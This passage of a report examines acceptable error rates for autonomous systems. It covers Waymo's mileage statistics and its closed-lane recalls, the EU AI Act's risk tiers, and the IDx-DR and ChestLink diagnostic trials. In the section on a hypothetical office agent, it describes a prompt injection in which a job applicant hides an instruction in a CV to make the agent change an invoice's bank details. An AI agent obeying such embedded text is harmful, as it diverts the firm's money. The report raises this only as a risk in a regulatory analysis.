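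*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The report used the US rates for 2013 as its benchmark: 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. All the results in the table use 95% confidence.

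| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first row applies the rule of three to miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. The second row is based on the roughly (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures needed to estimate a rate to within 20%. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

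For the last row, let H be the human rate and r the true rate of the driverless cars. The distance needed is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − r))².

The 1.645 is for 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Because the gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, a small improvement takes far more miles to prove than a large one. If the cars were 5% better than people, proving it would take 215 billion miles.

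Waymo's 271.3 million miles are more than enough for injuries on any row of the table. For deaths, they fall just short of the 275 million miles in the first row, which assumes no deaths. Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Counting that death regardless of fault, as Waymo's other comparisons do, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, but by chance they would cause one or none about 21% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

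RAND's benchmark is also only a rough match for city taxi driving. It includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it is based on the number of people killed, while Waymo counts cars in crashes.

The table's requirements run to billions of miles because they are based on a small improvement over human drivers, and a larger improvement would take fewer miles to prove. If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of proving that they beat the human rate. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

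But this combines miles driven by many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's cars and software make it hard to draw firm conclusions. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. Both are right. A version used for one month would drive about 16 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes but only 0.2 deaths, so a month is long enough to detect a large change in the injury rate but not in the death rate.

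Simulation can fill part of the gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but this method can only test the software on the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers already have.

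Kalra and Paddock mainly concluded that test-driving could not prove safety before release. Waymo's record doesn't contradict this, because the company collected most of its evidence after release, while carrying passengers among other road users. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

### Driving into closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and on April 19 the same thing happened five more times, according to The Washington Times (2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide and issued a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes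 the entries to the cars failing to recognise construction zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the problem, but on November 9 three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. These appear to be the three that entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, although Sataua dates that incident to November 5, before the update. Rivers reports that on November 10 another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

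On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing their repeated entries into zones where people were working. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, for the second time that year.

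On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already solved the problem with police directions when it filed. Its remedy so far for the closed lanes is to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these work-zone entries, so they would not have changed its crash statistics even if those had included freeways. They also have no human benchmark, because crash records leave out people who drive into work zones without hitting anything. Under a reliability requirement based only on injury crashes, the problem would have counted only after someone was hurt. California's regulator instead treated entering a work zone as the failure and acted on about a dozen cases.

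### One fault in every car

Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make mistakes for different reasons and mostly at different times. NHTSA's record of a Waymo recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 1,212 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. Later recalls concerned cars that moved off while a school bus still had its stop signals on, and cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes.

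The average error rate does not distinguish between independent and shared errors. On May 18, seven of Waymo's cars entered a closed lane. Suppose seven human drivers approach such a closure, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it. The chance that all seven enter is 1 in 10²¹. Now suppose seven robotaxis share software that misreads one closure in 1,000, and every car misreads the same ones. Their average error rate is the same as the human drivers', but the chance that all seven enter is 1 in 1,000.

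The contrast is less extreme in practice. A badly placed sign will confuse many people, just as some inputs caused several of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs to fail together. Two Waymo cars may also respond differently to the same closure because they reach it in different traffic. But people still vary in how they read a confusing sign, and some will notice that the driver in front has made a mistake.

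Shared software has an advantage too, since one correction can reach the whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers. Waymo had already updated every affected car by the time it filed the school-bus recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). But the correction has to work, and the one on November 6 did not prevent three more entries. Companies that run thousands of copies of one AI agent are in the same position. They need to limit both each copy's error rate and how many copies can take a risky action before someone stops them all.

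### The average driver and the careful one

The average human driver is an odd standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Removing the crashes that involve alcohol would lower the benchmark from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, if drunk drivers account for little of the mileage. Driverless taxis would then have to drive about 466 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that their rate is below the benchmark.

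Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim is stricter, because a company could meet the second by replacing bad drivers with mediocre software.

United Nations vehicle rules, which many countries apply, use a similar human benchmark. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It prohibits these systems from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Where it sets no specific value, the standard is a competent and careful human driver. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies on safety cases, audits of manufacturers and monitoring of vehicles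 in service.

A careful driver is a useful standard for single actions. A careful driver doesn't drive between cones into a work zone, so a regulator can call it a failure when a driverless taxi does, without waiting for an injury or calculating a rate. But the standard can't be used to set an acceptable failure rate. Careful drivers also make mistakes, and nobody knows how many per million miles, because the available mileage data don't separate them from other drivers. In tests of how well its software avoids collisions, Waymo uses a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it says it can't produce a crash rate for such drivers because people aren't always sober and attentive.

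For ordinary injuries, Waymo's crash rate is so far below the human average that it may also be below the rate for careful drivers. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

### Whether beating the average is enough

The case for accepting "better than average" is that delay also leads to deaths. Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can fail to detect a real improvement, and that the resulting delay would prolong the risks from human drivers, who were involved in crashes that killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. Waymo cites a later RAND modelling study in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove, 55 of them causing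 serious injury or death.

Reimer regards human drivers as a reasonable starting point but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand, partly because people expect more of machines than of each other. Another reason, which doesn't depend on public opinion, is that an average can offset a new danger to road workers with fewer crashes at intersections, even though different people benefit. Past performance may also not carry over to new places. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that the safety data come only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

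The argument about delay is strongest when the choice is between running the whole service and stopping it. On the evidence so far, stopping Waymo's cars on city streets would probably lead to more injuries. The argument is much weaker as a defence of one use with a known fault, because a regulator can restrict only that use. California did this in November 2026 when it barred the driverless cars from freeways, where Waymo had too few miles to compare with human drivers, and let them continue on the streets where their record was good.

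## The EU AI Act's risk tiers

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems in almost every industry into risk tiers, each with different duties. A system's tier depends on what it is for, not on how often it fails. The Act specifies in advance which uses are dangerous, whereas California's regulator restricted one use of Waymo's cars after they had failed at it.

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four risk tiers. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, if their makers meet requirements on testing, human oversight and accuracy. Makers of chatbots and image generators have lighter transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. Makers of most other software, such as spam filters, have no such duties.

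### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers products, such as machinery and medical devices, that are regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit.

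Both routes depend on the intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that legislators set the tiers by judging types of use in the abstract, leaving part of the concrete assessment to the provider or deployer. A tool that ranks job applicants and errs once in a million cases is therefore high-risk, while one that pays invoices and errs once in ten usually isn't.

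Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. Recruitment software that schedules interviews qualifies, but software that scores applicants' answers does not. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work, is never exempt.

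The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and must document and register that decision. Having a person approve the results doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk tier. The Act requires human review of systems in that tier, whereas the earlier cost formula counts review as a way to reduce the expected loss.

### What the Act requires about errors

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them by design as far as is technically feasible, and control those it can't eliminate. The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard as well as for the system as a whole, so a provider can't offset an unacceptable risk of discrimination by performing unusually well elsewhere. Aviation's separate limits for each class of failure have the same effect, but they are numerical,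 while the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's intended purpose. Providers choose the thresholds themselves. Setting them before testing prevents a provider from adjusting them to fit the results, but the Article doesn't specify how strict they should be.

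*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that uses no numeric scores. Researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each fundamental right. They don't average across rights, so a severe risk to one right stays visible. Without numbers, however, two researchers could put the same failure rate on different levels.

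Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a high-risk system's life. The provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The declared figure can depend heavily on the metric. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. Software that rejects everyone is right about 950 people, so its accuracy is 95%, but the share of suitable applicants it accepts is 0%.

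Two systems with the same accuracy can reach different decisions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Two screening tools that are each correct for 90% of applicants can disagree on up to 20% of them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) applies this idea to how well a system performs for individuals, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

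Article 14 requires the provider to design the system for human oversight, so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Oversight must increase with the risk and the system's autonomy, but a person doesn't have to approve every action. The value of oversight depends on what the overseer sees. A recruiter who checks the 20 people that an agent has shortlisted from 1,000 may notice an unsuitable candidate, but will never see a good one among the 980 rejections. In the earlier review formula, d (the share of errors that the reviewer catches) is therefore zero for wrongful rejections, which are the errors that harm applicants.

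For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As with redundant software, the second check adds less if both people tend to make the same mistakes.

### Who chooses the error rate

None of these articles sets an acceptable error rate. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider initially chooses one and assesses its own compliance. National market surveillance authorities can later demand the provider's documents and order corrections, but they have no legal limit to compare with the provider's.

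Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU countries authorise to assess products. They mainly assess AI systems that fall under Annex I, such as those in devices that medical-device law already requires a notified body to examine, along with some biometric systems. A notified body can reject a provider's threshold as too lenient, but it too has no legally set figure to judge against.

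The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC could supply figures. They are writing harmonised standards, which are technical rules that providers may choose to follow. Providers that follow a standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act, but only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says the planned standard on accuracy and robustness covers performance metrics and testing frameworks. It will probably standardise how providers measure errors more than how many they may make, since no single error rate could suit both exam marking and water supply.

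The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act. It could clarify what "appropriate" accuracy requires, but only once a dispute reaches it, which may be long after a provider has chosen its threshold.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is prepared to bear to achieve its aims. It asks each organisation to set and document its own tolerance, taking account of any legal limits.

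In practice, the developer makes the first choice under both approaches, but under the Act an authority can challenge it. For a large company, breaching the high-risk duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Providers must now comply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027 for the products in Annex I.

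The law firm COBALT notes that transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, these bans start on December 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists other changes, including wider permission to process personal data to detect bias.

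One reason for the delay was that harmonised standards were not ready. *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its compliance work. The rest were still in development.

To save time, the two bodies will skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The draft on risk management reached consultation in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives May 30, 2027 as the publication date for the draft on logging. That would leave providers about six months to apply it before the Annex III duties begin.

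The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on May 19, 2026, and took comments until July 23. The guidelines won't be binding, even when final. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, says the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. But the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable.

There is little official text on AI agents. The Act doesn't define the term, and Nannini and colleagues found that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents by early 2026. The draft guidelines mention agents briefly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, members of an advisory forum set up under the Act discussed agents as a possible subject for future work.

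### One office agent, several purposes

Suppose a software company sells a general office agent, and a manager at another firm tells it in a single instruction to choose the best 20 of 1,000 job applicants, draft an email inviting them to interviews, and pay the job board's €5,000 invoice.

| Act | Tier if taken alone | What an error could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the email | Transparency duties at most | Embarrassment, or disclosure of applicants' details |
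| Screening the applicants | High-risk | Lost job opportunities, possibly through discrimination |
| Paying the invoice | No special duties | €5,000, or more if the agent misreads the amount |

The Act imposes no special duties for the payment because Annex III doesn't list paying bills. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that the draft guidelines count payment services as essential private services. But the relevant entry covers only systems that judge a person's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, so it doesn't cover a system that sends money to the wrong account, whatever the amount.

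The draft guidelines treat an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so it may be wrong to classify each action separately. The invitation email would probably count as part of the recruitment system. An email that only acknowledges an application would be exempt if separate software sent it, but could lose the exemption if it came from an agent that also ranks applicants.

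Screening CVs can affect the invoice payment, because an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to change the payee's bank details. The two tasks are therefore not fully separable, even though paying the invoice has no influence on who gets the job.

Classifying the whole agent as high-risk wouldn't necessarily fix this. Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a firm's own loss of €5,000 is unlikely to count as one. The provider would have many more duties but might still face no limit on wrong payments.

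### Who is responsible for the agent

The software company may be the provider of a high-risk system even if it never had recruitment in mind. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. DLA Piper reads this as a presumption against widely marketed tools and warns that it may be hard to rebut. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the draft as providing much-needed clarity on whether providers can avoid the high-risk tier by stating a narrower purpose.

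*Boiling the Frog* (2026) considers nearly the same case, an employee who uses a general agent to filter job applications, and concludes that the agent's provider must meet the high-risk duties. It relies partly on the draft's statement that human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose. But that statement concerns people who supervise a system, not users who put it to a new purpose, so the rule on broad marketing is a better basis for the conclusion.

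If a software company clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials, a firm that uses its agent to screen candidates anyway changes the agent's purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. The firm would then have to test and document a system it didn't build. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help, but not to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so the duty to prove reliability could fall on the party least able to do so.

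Nannini and colleagues write that companies selling general agents must therefore either restrict the intended purpose, by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest tier they can foresee. Technical restrictions seem more useful than contractual ones, because an agent that can't open applicants' files can't screen applicants, even if a manager asks it to.

The Act assigns a tier before a system goes on sale, but the user of a general agent sets its purpose with each instruction. Nannini and colleagues suggest also classifying each action when the agent proposes it, and basing the level of human oversight on that classification.

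Tiers based on purpose still cover harm to people outside the firm, which the firm's own cost calculation would miss. The manager has good reason to check a €5,000 payment because the firm would bear the loss. Wrongly rejecting an applicant costs the firm little if another of the 1,000 applicants is nearly as good, and the rejected applicant may never learn that software made the mistake. Without a rule based on purpose, the firm would tend to review the payment and neglect applicant screening.

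### Too coarse, and without a number

One criticism of the Act is that its tiers are too coarse. The same articles apply to software that shortlists apprentices and to a safety component in an electricity grid. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real". Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

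The coarseness is less serious because what each duty requires depends on the system's intended purpose. A residual risk that is acceptable for a shortlisting tool may not be acceptable for a power grid. But this flexibility leads to the other criticism, that providers have no numerical threshold to meet. If a company's screening tool correctly assesses 97% of applicants, the company can't tell whether that accuracy complies with the Act, and a wrongly rejected applicant can't easily prove a violation.

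Defenders of the Act's approach can reply that a law covering every sector can't set sensible figures for each one. Too strict a limit would keep useful systems off the market, while too lenient a limit would protect providers who could easily do better. A wrong figure might also last for decades. Aviation regulators still use their one-in-a-billion limit from the 1960s. Even the Omnibus, which had moving deadlines as one of its main purposes, took about eight months from proposal to publication.

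This is a good argument against one error rate for all high-risk systems, but a weaker one against any official figures. The Act already presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has the capabilities that lead to extra duties, and the Commission can amend that threshold without a new act of Parliament. Legislators could have provided for error limits in particular uses in the same way, with sector regulators proposing the numbers.

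Even without official limits, the Act could require providers to publish more about the figures they choose. If a declared accuracy of 95% comes from 95 correct results in 100 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. With 9,500 correct results in 10,000 tests, the range narrows to 94.6% to 95.4%. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the accuracy and the metric, but not expressly the number of tests. Test reports belong in the technical documentation, which authorities can demand but deployers and job applicants have no general right to see.

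## An eye-screening device that diagnoses without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The maker of IDx-DR discussed numerical targets with the FDA and set them before testing the device, whereas the EU AI Act leaves the provider of a high-risk system to choose its own error threshold.

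Staff at a primary care clinic photograph each of the patient's eyes twice. The software, IDx-DR, checks whether the pictures are clear enough, then reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should be retested later. IDx-DR isn't an AI agent, because it makes one decision and takes no further steps. But no specialist checks that decision before the patient goes home, so somebody had to set an acceptable error rate.

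The device is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

### The trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR at ten US primary care practices on people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the data were final. The clinic staff who took the pictures had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and a scan of the retina. Three expert readers graded the photographer's pictures by majority vote without knowing what IDx-DR had reported.

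Of the 900 people who enrolled, 819 had both a result from IDx-DR and a grade from the experts. IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and missed the other 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease, a specificity of 89.5%, and wrongly flagged the other 65. The table shows the trial's main estimates, which differ slightly from these raw shares because they come from a statistical model.

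| | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the device exceeded its targets of 85% and 82.5%. Its best estimates were above those targets, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. To count as a success, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, which it did easily. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity was above 85%, a trial with the same observed rate would have needed about 750 people with the disease instead of 198. A requirement of "85% sensitivity" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the best estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach 85%.

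Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of retinopathy. These recruits made up 101 of the 198 people with the disease. The paper adjusts specificity for this recruitment but not sensitivity, although severe disease is easier to detect. IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 sight-threatening cases and 136 of the other 160, or 85%. In a clinic with fewer severe cases, its overall sensitivity would probably be closer to 85%.

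An almost identical version had reached 97% in a laboratory study. The researchers attribute the drop to a more demanding reference standard, less experienced photographers and less selective recruitment. A clinic that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the device to miss 3 cases in 100, but in the trial it missed about 13 in 100.

Whether missing 13 in 100 cases is acceptable depends on what would happen without the device. Earlier studies that used the same grading scale found that ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, but those ophthalmologists did not examine this trial's patients. Fewer than half of people with diabetes in the US have their eyes examined as often as recommended. A perfect examiner who saw half of all patients would find half of the cases, and IDx-DR would find as many by screening 57% of patients.

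### Patients without a readable image

IDx-DR gave no result for 33 of the 852 people whom the experts had graded, even after repeated attempts and drops to widen the pupils. Ten of the 33 had the disease. (The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, gives the number without a result as 33 in one place and 38 in another.)

The main estimates leave these people out, but a clinic has to decide what to do with them. If it sent them all home, the screening programme would detect 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. Clinics that follow the label would instead retest them immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. If a clinic referred them all, 183 of the 208 people with the disease, or 88%, would reach a specialist. However, the share of people without the disease who are sent home would fall from 89.5% to 86.3%.

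When the software gives no result, it escalates the case, which improves safety only if someone sees the patient afterwards. If a reliability requirement excluded cases without a result, a developer could raise the measured sensitivity by having the software refuse difficult images.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

About a quarter of the people in the trial had more than mild retinopathy. Suppose instead that a clinic uses a device with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity to screen 10,000 people, 500 of whom have it. The table compares this device with one that always reports no disease.

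| | Device like IDx-DR | Device that clears everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 435 | 0 |
| Cases missed | 65 | 500 |
| People referred without the disease | 950 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 95% |

The device that finds nothing scores well on accuracy, like the software in the earlier example that rejects every job applicant. The ranking can change if we weight missed cases and unnecessary referrals differently. The device like IDx-DR finds 435 more cases but makes 950 unnecessary referrals, so it is better if missing a case is more than about 2.2 times as bad as referring someone unnecessarily.

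A patient can't work out how likely a result is to be right from sensitivity and specificity alone, because that also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, 73% of the people whom IDx-DR flagged had the disease. In the clinic with fewer cases, only 435 of the 1,385 people flagged would have it, or 31%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Negative results would be right 99.2% of the time there, compared with 95.7% in the trial. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires manufacturers to report sensitivity, specificity, and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, all with confidence intervals. It doesn't set a minimum for any of them, so the targets for IDx-DR were specific to that device, unlike aviation's published limits.

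In its decision summary, the FDA treats missed disease as the main risk, because a false alarm only leads to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway. It accepts the missed cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings provide more chances to find it. IDx-DR's errors are unlikely to be independent, however, so two screenings in a row would probably miss more than the 1.6% of cases expected if each independently missed 12.6%. In a separate test, staff photographed 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them every readable set of images produced the same result. Repeating the screening a year later therefore helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see.

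A single sensitivity figure also combines mild disease with disease that could soon blind someone. IDx-DR detected all 16 cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. It detected 16 of 19 cases in which the scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina, a sensitivity of 84% with a confidence interval from 60% to 97%. The trial therefore measured the device's overall sensitivity much more precisely than its sensitivity to the most serious disease.

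### Chest X-rays that software may clear on its own

A diagnostic system usually produces a score, and its operating point is the score above which it reports disease. IDx-DR's developers fixed this threshold before the trial. A lower threshold would have caught more disease but raised more false alarms. Under the review formula given earlier, if missing a case is 50 times as bad as a referral, the device should refer anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 2%.

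ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is set to miss almost no abnormal chest X-rays. It reports an X-ray by itself only if it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In 2022 it obtained the CE mark, which allows a device to be sold in the EU.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) reports a test of ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, while the hospitals' reports had identified about 72%. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so radiologists would still have had to read more than 90% of all the X-rays.

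Even with that cautious setting, 10 of the 130 films it cleared were abnormal, or 1 in 13, because most of these hospital patients had something wrong. If the same sensitivity and specificity held in a group where only 10% of films were abnormal, about 1 in 280 cleared films would be abnormal.

In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues tested another company's software at several operating points on 1,961 chest X-rays.

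| Sensitivity | Abnormal films missed, of 1,231 | Normal films cleared, of 730 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | About 1 | 179 |
| 99.0% | About 12 | 344 |
| 98.0% | About 25 | 385 |

Lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% saves radiologists from reading about 15 normal films for each extra abnormal film missed. Lowering it further to 98.0% saves them from reading only about three more for each extra miss. A hospital might accept the first trade and refuse the second, but it can't make that choice if the supplier reports performance at only one setting.

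The researchers also set the software to miss as many abnormal films as the radiologists' reports had. At that setting, the software missed critical findings in 27 films, while the reports missed them in 14.

### The error rates hospital staff would accept

Doctors and their colleagues may want AI to make fewer errors than people do. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked staff of a Copenhagen radiology department what error rate they would accept from people and from AI in reports on knee arthritis. The average answer was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

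The sample was 44 people at a morning meeting in February 2022, including radiographers, secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists. The researchers excluded a 45th person, who accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, narrowing the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. The department had just started using an AI system for knee X-rays, and the system had misclassified its first patient.

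That system had a 13% error rate in an earlier test at the hospital, while human readers disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases. The AI was about as accurate as people but made nearly twice as many errors as the staff would accept from it. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that mistrust may explain the difference, and they don't think AI always needs a lower error rate, especially where it could relieve a staff shortage.

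There may be reasons besides mistrust for a stricter limit. Plesner and colleagues' second study shows that software can make worse mistakes than people at the same overall rate, and every copy of a program can repeat the same mistake. We can't tell from the survey whether the staff considered this, because they were asked only how often mistakes would be acceptable, without separating missed disease from false alarms or minor errors from serious ones. A hospital with those concerns could limit serious misses directly.

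### How device standards treat probability

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. To estimate the likelihood, a manufacturer can split it into the chance that the device creates a dangerous situation and the chance that the situation then leads to harm.

Suppose 5% of patients have retinopathy, a device misses 13% of them, and 2% of those it misses lose some sight before anyone else finds the disease. The chance of harm is then 0.05 × 0.13 × 0.02, or 13 in 100,000 screenings. More frequent screening could reduce that number even with the same software, because missed cases would have less time to get worse before the next screening.

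The manufacturer decides which combinations of severity and probability are acceptable. It has to reduce risk by safer design where possible, then by protective measures, and only then by warnings. It must also judge the residual risk of the device as a whole. Like the AI Act, the standard doesn't set a figure for acceptable risk.

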